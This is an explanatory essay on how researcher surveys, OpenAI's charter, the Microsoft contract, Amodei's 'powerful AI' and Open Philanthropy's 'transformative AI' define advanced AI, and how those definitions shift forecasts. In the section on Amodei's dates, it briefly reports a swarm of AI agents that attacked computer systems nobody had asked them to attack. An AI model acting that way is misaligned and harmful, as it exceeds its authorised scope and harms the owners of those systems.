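# HLMI, AGI, "powerful AI" and transformative AI: how the definitions differ and what that does to forecasts

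## How the researcher surveys define human-level AI

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can do, but the term has no agreed definition, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. In a large survey in October 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report that some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and others now say that it has arrived.

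Forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. The surveyed researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, with a companion question on "full automation of labor" (FAOL). OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work (charter AGI), while its contract with Microsoft reportedly defined "sufficient AGI" by dollars of profit. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes of "powerful AI". The funder Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" (TAI), which it defines by the size of the change that AI brings about.

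Definitions of human-level AI differ on which tasks count (all, most, or only those a person can do at a computer) and which humans set the standard (typical workers or the best in the field). They also differ on whether the machine must be cheaper than the person or only as good, and on who decides when it has reached human level.

The date may refer to feasibility, when someone could build a system able to do the work, or to adoption, when people actually use it for the work. A technology can work long before its effects appear. Sarma and colleagues note that in American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after factories first took up electric power. They add that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

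### What HLMI requires

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences about HLMI since 2016. In the question's wording, given in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a juror, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." They are also asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

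The strictest word in the definition of HLMI is "every". One of the 39 individual tasks in the 2023 survey was to physically install the wiring in a new home, given only a one-sentence instruction and whatever a human electrician would know about the house. A system that could prove theorems and write all the world's software would still fall short of HLMI if nobody could build a machine to pull cable through a wall. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents gave the wiring task a 50% chance of being feasible within 17 years, or by around 2040.

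"Unaided" excludes systems that need human help. A program that drafts sound contracts only if a lawyer checks every clause doesn't count, even though it may make the lawyer several times as productive.

The phrase "more cheaply" adds a cost requirement. Another of the 39 tasks is folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. A robot that did this at $200 an hour would meet that milestone but not HLMI, because the employee would cost the shop less. So the date of HLMI depends on what chips, electricity and robot parts cost, as well as on how capable the software is.

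The definition leaves some of the questions above unanswered. "Human workers" could mean the average electrician or the best one. The jury clause keeps HLMI from being impossible by definition, but respondents have to decide how broadly to apply it. If patients prefer a human nurse, respondents could count that as an intrinsic advantage of being human or as a part of nursing that machines do worse. A forecasting website has to specify what evidence will settle a question, but survey respondents can forecast HLMI without such criteria, and no one judges whether it has arrived.

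The term HLMI also predates this definition. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave it an even chance around 2040 to 2050. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, deliberately made that earlier wording more demanding and pointed out that looser versions should, other things being equal, draw earlier dates. Readers still confuse the two definitions. For example, the methods chapter by Sarma and colleagues attaches the "most human professions" wording to the 2023 result.

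### The forecasts of October 2023

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team wrote to every author they could reach from the 2022 proceedings of six leading venues, offering $50 for taking part. They heard from 2,778 people, 15% of those with working addresses. Each person saw a random part of the questionnaire, so the HLMI result rests on 1,714 answers. The survey was the largest of AI researchers up to then, but Katja Grace, who leads the project, notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that O'Donovan and colleagues have since run one 53% larger, with a response rate of 4%.

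Nobody simply named a year. Each respondent gave three points, for instance a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To each set of three, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters that starts at zero and climbs towards certainty. Write $F_i(t)$ for the probability that respondent $i$'s curve gives to HLMI by year $t$. The group's forecast is the plain average of the $n$ curves at every year:

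$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The median date is the year in which $\bar F$ reaches 0.5, even if no respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by that year. For example, if half the respondents gave a 90% chance of HLMI by some year and the other half gave 10%, that year would be the median date.

Calculated this way, the chance of HLMI was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The same method applied to the earlier rounds, and to FAOL, gives these years:

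| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The median date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in about fourteen months. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude came out during those months. Respondents based the 2047 estimate on the systems they had seen by 2023.

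AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still had to treat the 2023 round as the most recent large survey.

### Why full automation of labor comes 69 years later

The definition of full automation of labor (FAOL) is close to that of HLMI but refers to occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition includes the same clause about juries and the same reminder to think of feasibility. Full automation of labor is reached when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than humans. Another part of the sample, 774 people, answered the FAOL question.

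The median date for FAOL is 69 years later than the median date for HLMI. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. The dates should be similar, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation, whether an occupation is a set of tasks or one large task. A consistent person's probability for FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as for HLMI. If anything, FAOL looks slightly easier, since it requires only that the machines *could* be built. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the gap can hardly come from a difference between the two groups.

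Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for it. They suggest several possible explanations, and the published answers give some evidence for judging between them.

Respondents may not think of an occupation as a sum of tasks. A surgeon also decides whether to operate, calms a frightened family and answers for the result. These are tasks too, so the phrase "every task" in the HLMI question covers them. If respondents left them out when they read the question, they were forecasting something easier than its wording describes.

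Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without disruption. Respondents asked about FAOL may have allowed for war, collapse or a ban. This difference alone can't explain much of the gap. Adamczewski (2024) summarises the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent asked about FAOL gave it a 10% chance within 50 years. For disruption alone to explain that gap, respondents would have to think it about 80% likely that something stops the automation of work. Using means instead of medians lowers this to about 55%, which is still a surprisingly high risk for respondents to leave unmentioned.

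The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before they reached FAOL, respondents dated the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. Surgeon and AI researcher also have later median dates than HLMI. Taken together, the respondents expected machines to do every task before they could do surgery, which is incoherent. This means the dates become later as soon as the questions are about occupations, even before they ask about all of them.

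Grace and colleagues gave two more possible explanations in the preprint, based on testing the questions on people. The journal version of October 2025 no longer lists them. One was that people picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks. The write-in answers about the last job to be automated count against this. The largest group, 91 answers, named work in computing and mathematics, and the next largest, 77, named the sciences. Building trades are not among the five most common groups.

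The other possible explanation was that respondents took FAOL to mean adoption, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in a review of the field, describing FAOL as a target that requires economic deployment as well as capability. A researcher who spends fifteen minutes on the whole survey could easily make it too. Respondents who believed that machines will be able to do all jobs by mid-century, but that employers, regulators and customers will take several more decades to let them, would produce a gap of about the right kind.

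My ranking would be a guess, and the published data can't separate a misreading from the effect of thinking about hard cases first. An experiment could separate them by skipping the occupation questions for a random half of the FAOL group and checking whether that half gives a different date.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. Extended in a straight line, the median answer reaches human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. They call this only rough evidence for the HLMI date, because no particular share of research areas has to reach human level before machines can do everything.

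### Two ways to ask, and two ways to average

The wording of the question also affects forecasts, even when the definition of HLMI stays the same. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers are points on a curve of probability over time, so a person with a settled opinion would produce the same curve either way. With fixed probabilities, the 50% point came 17 years after the survey, around 2040. With fixed years, it came 34 years after, around 2057.

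The difference appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski gives, so curve fitting doesn't explain it. The median respondent in the first group gave 20 years for a 50% chance, while the median respondent in the second group gave a 30% chance at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. All three rounds showed an effect in this direction. Nobody knows which version of the question produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally, and the 2047 figure combines the two.

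Adamczewski extends the blending, arguing that if HLMI and FAOL describe the same event, they are two framings of one question and a headline figure should combine them. Reporting them separately lets readers choose between them. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the preprint and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

The reanalysis gives the two questions equal weight and changes two technical steps. It replaces the gamma curves, which can't always pass through all three of a person's points, with more flexible curves that do, though this makes almost no difference to the total. It also uses the median probability for each year instead of the mean, which matters more at the ends of the curve. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so the mean falls between the clusters, where there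 are few respondents. With the original method, the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Combined in this way, the answers give a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103 that machines could do all tasks or occupations. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of estimates for 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from including the FAOL answers, since the new technical steps barely change the median date for each question taken separately.

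Adamczewski argues for including the FAOL answers because scientists routinely combine things that are partly alike, and the original team already combines answers to its fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. This argument holds if both groups were estimating when automation would be feasible. If a good share of the FAOL group was estimating when it would be adopted, 2073 averages the dates of two different events and is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski reports only moderate confidence that merging the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence in the switch from mean to median.

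## OpenAI's charter definition of AGI and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a lower bar than HLMI, because the machines have to outperform people at most valuable work rather than every task, and they don't have to be cheaper. Machines that met the HLMI definition would also be able to do most valuable work, so charter AGI could come decades sooner than HLMI and should come no later, apart from any delay between knowing how to build the machines and building them.

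The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply that rule, OpenAI would need a median date for charter AGI, which requires a settled definition of the term.

### What the wording leaves open

"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages. Give each kind of work $i$ a weight $w_i$, and let $b_i$ be 1 if the system outperforms humans at it and 0 if not. The system is charter AGI when

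$$\frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i} > \frac{1}{2}$$

Counting tasks gives every task the same weight. Counting jobs weights each occupation by the number of people in it, and counting wages weights it by their total pay.

Whether a system meets the charter's definition can depend on whether work is measured by jobs, wages or tasks. In an economy where 60 workers do physical jobs for $30,000 a year and 40 do desk jobs for $80,000, a system that beats people at all the desk jobs and none of the others would cover 40% of the jobs but 64% of the wages. A system that beats people at 70% of the tasks in every job, but can't do any job from start to finish, would meet the definition only if work is measured by tasks.

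Another problem with using wages is that they change as machines improve. If a machine makes translation nearly free, translators' pay may shrink to a tiny part of all wages. People will then earn their wages mostly from work they still do better than machines, so a test based on current wages will get harder to pass each time machines master another kind of work. Using the wages of a fixed year would avoid this, but the charter doesn't specify one.

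Read literally, "economically valuable work" includes roofing, nursing and the home wiring from the researcher survey, though many readers assume it means work at a computer. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, paraphrases the definition for Fortune as covering most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks, done as well as a human or better. Neither "cognitive" nor "as well" is in the charter, and both make the target easier to reach, the first by removing the need for robots.

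The charter also leaves unclear which humans the system has to outperform. OpenAI's other descriptions of AGI imply different standards. When it announced Microsoft's first investment, OpenAI (2019) described a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A program that keeps accounts better than the average bookkeeper would count towards charter AGI without being a world expert in anything. A system with world-class command of every academic subject would fit the 2019 description but might fail at most paid work, because little of that work is academic.

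The charter's "highly autonomous" is a weaker condition than the survey's "unaided". An agent that works alone all day and then waits for a manager's approval is arguably highly autonomous but not unaided. The charter also has no cost condition, so a system that did an accountant's work better than the accountant would qualify even if it used $5,000 of computing a day and no employer would choose it.

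The charter doesn't specify who decides when AGI exists. OpenAI later gave that decision to its own board, at a point when it could cost Microsoft a great deal of money. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the company's description of its structure: "The board determines when we've attained AGI."

### The Microsoft contract, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In return, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal excluded AGI. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item, reports that the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically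 valuable work".

The contract's definition uses the charter's wording, except that "systems" has become "a system". A collection of specialised programs, each better than people at one trade, could arguably count as AGI under the charter, but under the contract a single system would have to do all of that work.

Excluding AGI fitted OpenAI's financial structure. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reports that OpenAI capped its first backers' profits at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit that controlled the company. Microsoft had a different cap, which OpenAI wouldn't disclose. OpenAI told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap, so most of its value would go to humanity. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the exclusion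 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

In 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and as Microsoft was investing another $10 billion, the two companies added a second test to the contract, for "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that its AI could generate the maximum profits that investors could claim under their caps. Microsoft's cap was then $92 billion and later rose. Microsoft had to approve the method the board used to decide this.

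The test became public in December 2024, also through The Information. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the key passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under it, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. OpenAI's documents put the total at about $100 billion.

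The reported test was whether a system could generate $100 billion in total profit, with no requirement to earn it in one year. A company making a loss could pass with a system that it hadn't yet put on sale, provided that the board could show what the system would earn. Many people took the test to mean that AGI was $100 billion in profit. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, written without access to the original report, assumed that the figure was annual and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever", since OpenAI had never made a profit.

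Accounts differ on how this test combined with the original one, under which the board could find that AGI existed. In the passage Willison quotes, a system must be able to generate the profits to count as AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, summarising the same report, describes the profit requirement as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have to meet both. According to The Decoder's later article, the companies expanded the original AGI clause in 2023 to include sufficient AGI, which could mean there were two separate triggers.

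Microsoft's rights lasted until the later of the two dates if OpenAI needed both findings, or until the earlier one if either was enough. Requiring both makes more commercial sense, because an investor putting in $10 billion had little reason to give OpenAI a second way out. But the 2023 agreement isn't public, and its wording could be more complicated than either summary. The reports also differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. A source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed up to 2030, whether or not it was AGI, while the site's later article describes a risk that the board could cut off access before then.

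A low bar for AGI would have suited OpenAI, which could have declared AGI early and sold its best technology elsewhere. Microsoft wanted a high bar or none. Nolan reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model. The Wall Street Journal's sources, cited by The Decoder, said the contract prohibited Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. If they were right, Microsoft had another reason to dislike a low bar, because it would have left fewer systems that Microsoft was allowed to build.

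The companies argued over the clause for much of 2025, while OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. One compromise under discussion would have replaced AGI with "artificial superintelligence", moving the trigger further into the future. The October 2025 agreement kept AGI but took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2025) announced that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made.

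The new agreement also limited the effect of declaring AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Verified AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which otherwise ran to 2030. The announcement did not define AGI, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear which definition the panel would use.

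In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal stood. They confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but again did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

The clause ended two months later, when OpenAI (2026) published new terms on 27 April. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The post doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause had ended, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract. The day before OpenAI published the terms,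 Altman (2026) restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity in *Our principles*, without defining AGI.

### Profit and growth as tests of AGI

The charter's definition works as a statement of purpose because nothing in particular happens when someone decides it has been met. But a contract that ends one party's valuable rights at that point needs a test that both sides, and if necessary a court, can apply. OpenAI and Microsoft could have argued for years about whether to measure "most" by jobs or wages. A dollar threshold at least has an agreed unit, and this one was connected to the deal because once the investors could expect their maximum return, OpenAI would owe them nothing more.

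The $100 billion threshold is a reasonable point at which to end an investor's rights, but it is a poor measure of what an AI system can do. A company can make that much from something narrow, as the largest technology firms have done with phones and search advertising. Since the reported figure was a total, a product that earned $5 billion a year would reach it in 20 years without becoming any more general.

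An AI system might also meet the charter's definition of AGI but earn its developer almost nothing. If three companies had systems that could do most human work, they might compete until prices barely covered the cost of chips and electricity, and the benefit would go to their customers. A government could also forbid the sale of the best system.

The threshold also depended on the investors' caps. When Microsoft's maximum rose above $92 billion, sufficient AGI became harder to reach, though the technology hadn't changed. The test was also less objective than it seems from the dollar figure, because it concerned what a system *could* earn. The board would have had to forecast prices, costs and competition for a product that might not be on sale, which helps explain why Microsoft insisted on approving the method.

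The Decoder reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as "AGI hype" and benchmark-hacking, and argued that the real test would be the world economy growing by 10% a year. At that rate the economy would double in a little over seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, which is closer to the recent pace.

Growth is harder to game than a benchmark, and it doesn't depend on how a developer and its customers divide the profits. But Nadella's test measures adoption, so AGI as the charter defines it could exist for years before growth reached 10%, and regulation or a shortage of electricity might keep growth from ever reaching it. The test would also work poorly as a contract trigger, because nobody could tell from world output whose AI caused the growth. A test met so late would have suited Microsoft while the clause was in force, but the argument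 for judging AI by its economic effects doesn't depend on Microsoft's interests.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, and Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Days earlier, Altman had called AGI a very poorly defined term.

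Brockman was no more precise. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term. At the start of the year, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, with Microsoft's revenue share at stake, but by September OpenAI could use the term without contractual consequences.

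The closest thing to an argument was based on Astra's ability to use a computer. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) reports Brockman's account that OpenAI had the idea in its earliest days of an agent that would work as people do, through pixels, a keyboard and a mouse. Brockman considers Astra the first agent to do this in a really useful way. Until now, engineers have had to build a separate connection to each program an AI system uses. An agent that can operate any software made for people doesn't need those connections, and could in principle attempt any job done at a screen.

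This is a good reason to call Astra general. The charter definition also requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which includes a lot that isn't done at a screen.

The AGI Society, which represents researchers who were using the term long before the companies did, replied a week later. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines Brockman's statement and one by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that "AGI has arrived". It objects that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold. It also distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. That distinction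 would have mattered under the 2019 contract, which referred to a single "system".

The charter's wording can stand in for the definition that Brockman didn't give. OpenAI's published results for Astra include 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which both test professional work. These scores measure success on the tests' own tasks, whereas "most" in the charter refers to the share of work at which machines beat people, so a score above or below 50% doesn't show whether Astra meets the definition. On Agents' Last Exam, for example, Astra would outperform skilled people if they scored 40% but be far behind them if they scored 95%.

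Even with a human score for comparison, someone would have to show that the tasks represent the economy, weighted by jobs or by wages, and decide how to treat physical work. The scores do bear on autonomy, because an employer would probably want a person to check the results of an agent that scores 59% or 41%, and it's hard to call an agent highly autonomous if its work needs constant checking.

Astra has beaten people on ARC-AGI-3, a test that does include a human baseline. An agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. The AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But these tasks aren't paid work, and the test's makers warn against treating a top score as proof of AGI. The score also depends on which surrounding software counts as part of "the system". Astra got 62.7% with the standard setup and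 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Researchers who have thought about AGI for decades disagree about Astra too. Musser interviewed several of them for the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were general though not very capable. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. Astra therefore outperforms Goertzel at that work only if performance includes speed as well as quality.

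## Amodei's "powerful AI" and Open Philanthropy's "transformative AI"

Some people who forecast advanced AI avoid the term AGI. Dario Amodei defines "powerful AI" by a list of abilities, while Open Philanthropy defines "transformative AI" (TAI) by its effect on the world, whatever abilities produce that effect.

### The six properties of powerful AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei calls AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". The essay is about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and government in the five to ten years after it becomes powerful enough, so he needed to say when those years begin. He defines powerful AI as a model, or several models working together, with six properties, and repeats the definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

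The first is intelligence. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. The comparison is only approximate, because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics or programming.

It also has every interface a remote worker has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can use these to order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions more skillfully than the most capable humans.

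The third property is autonomy. The model can do a task that takes hours, days or weeks as a smart employee would, "asking for clarification as necessary". Allowing such questions makes this condition looser than that of the researcher surveys, which require machines to work "unaided".

Powerful AI has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones.

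The fifth property is that the computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei noted in 2024 that AI systems already worked at about this speed, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in about twenty.

Finally, the copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some specially trained for particular jobs. Amodei summarizes all six properties as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

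### How powerful AI compares with HLMI

Powerful AI has to meet a higher standard of skill than HLMI. The surveys' definition requires HLMI to beat "human workers", which could mean average ones, while Amodei requires more skill than anyone has. Powerful AI also has to be fast and exist in very large numbers, whereas HLMI could be a separate, slow machine for each task.

But powerful AI covers less of the world's work than HLMI. "Most relevant fields" allows exceptions, so a model that outdid every scientist and programmer but wrote mediocre novels would probably qualify. It doesn't have to do physical work either. To wire a house, it could instruct an electrician, or operate a robot if a good enough one existed. If no such robot existed, the model would still be powerful AI, but HLMI would not exist yet.

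The further robotics lags behind AI, the more this exemption changes the date. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that AI would revolutionise robotics perhaps "another year or two" after the country of geniuses arrives. Someone who agrees would give similar dates for both targets, while someone who thinks useful robots are thirty years away would not.

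The definition doesn't require powerful AI to be cheaper than people, though the requirement for millions of copies has much the same effect. In the interview, Amodei put the cost of computing at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt. If a one-gigawatt data centre ran a million copies, each would cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year, less than most full-time salaries in rich countries.

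### What a million fast copies would amount to

Suppose that a million copies run at ten times human speed, day and night. A year has 8,760 hours, so in human working hours they would do

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 8{,}760 = 87.6 \text{ billion hours a year.}$$

A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year, so this equals the time of about 44 million such workers. At a hundred times human speed, it would be 438 million.

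The January 2026 essay uses a similar number. Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He also gives them a tenfold speed advantage. If they never slept, they would do the work of 2.2 billion full-time employees, so "country of geniuses" can refer to amounts of labor that differ by a factor of fifty.

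Working hours also overstate how much faster anything would get done. Many projects involve waiting for cells to grow, for a factory to deliver a part or for patients to respond to a drug. Let $f$ be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and let $s$ be how many times faster the AI thinks. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

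If thinking takes 40% of a project's time, an AI that thinks ten times as fast finishes the project only about 1.6 times as fast. Thinking a hundred times as fast raises that to about 1.7.

Amodei accepts this limit and argues that having many copies partly makes up for it. He thinks most important discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue hundreds of them at once. He guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time to run.

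Powerful AI is a feasibility target, so it arrives when the model exists, before the cured diseases and economic growth that come later. Amodei expects people to still have a place in the economy for a while after it arrives, especially in physical work, so powerful AI could exist well before machines can do every job.

### Amodei's dates

In October 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but could also take much longer. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be one to two years away or "considerably further out". He saw a "decent chance" of the shorter timescale and a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few years.

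"As early as" gives the near end of a range, so neither essay contains a median date to compare with the surveys' 2047. Amodei came closest to giving one in the early 2026 interview, when he told Patel he was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three, which puts his median between 2027 and early 2029. Some of his remaining doubt was about events such as an invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The rest was about work whose quality is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

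Amodei told Patel that his 2024 essay had predicted powerful AI "in 2026, maybe 2027", but the essay had offered 2026 only as an early possibility. Anthropic has predicted late 2026 or early 2027, but in the wording Patel read out, the systems need only match Nobel Prize winners, and the millions of copies are not mentioned. Anthropic's prediction could therefore come true before any system meets Amodei's full definition.

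Patel also pointed out that Anthropic wasn't spending as if the hunch were true. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run an actual country of human geniuses, because they could start their own companies if no existing one wanted to hire them. He wondered whether he and Amodei meant different things by the phrase. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might take one year, two or even five to follow, and a company that bought its computers a year too early could go bankrupt. On Amodei's account, the disagreement is about adoption, but Patel's point still has force because geniuses who can found companies shouldn't have to wait long for customers.

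By June 2026 the earliest date in Amodei's forecast, first made in 2024, had slipped only slightly, to 2027. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power, continued for "only a year or two longer".

Amodei's latest essays describe faster progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. He still placed "critical levels of capability" in the future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain".

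Parts of the definition are already met. An OpenAI model has settled the Navier–Stokes problem, so AI can prove unsolved theorems, and GPT-6 Astra works through a screen, keyboard and mouse. The September essay also gives some evidence that copies can collaborate. It describes a swarm of AI agents that acted as a devoted collective and attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Whether AI meets the definition's standard of skill is harder to judge, because Astra's scores on tests of professional work don't show how it compares with the best humans.

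The definition includes no test for whether a system has all six properties. When Patel raised the idea that AGI was basically here already and just spreading slowly, Amodei answered that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed, and said, "We don't have that now." So he expects people to recognise powerful AI by its effects, even though he defines it by its abilities.

### Open Philanthropy's two definitions of TAI

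Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, defined transformative AI (TAI) by its effects. It was deciding which causes to support and wanted to know how many people each might affect, and how deeply. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) asked which developments had mattered most in history and whether AI could compare with them. He roughly defined TAI as AI that changes civilisation at least as much as farming or industrialisation did.

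Karnofsky defined TAI by its effect because AI might change the world without resembling a human mind. It might outperform people in a wide range of jobs or only speed up a few important areas of science. This also let him set aside questions such as whether machines could be conscious.

Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a detailed one. AI is transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

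- **Science:** AI systems could do everything that human scientists would need to do, unaided, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- **Jobs:** AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.
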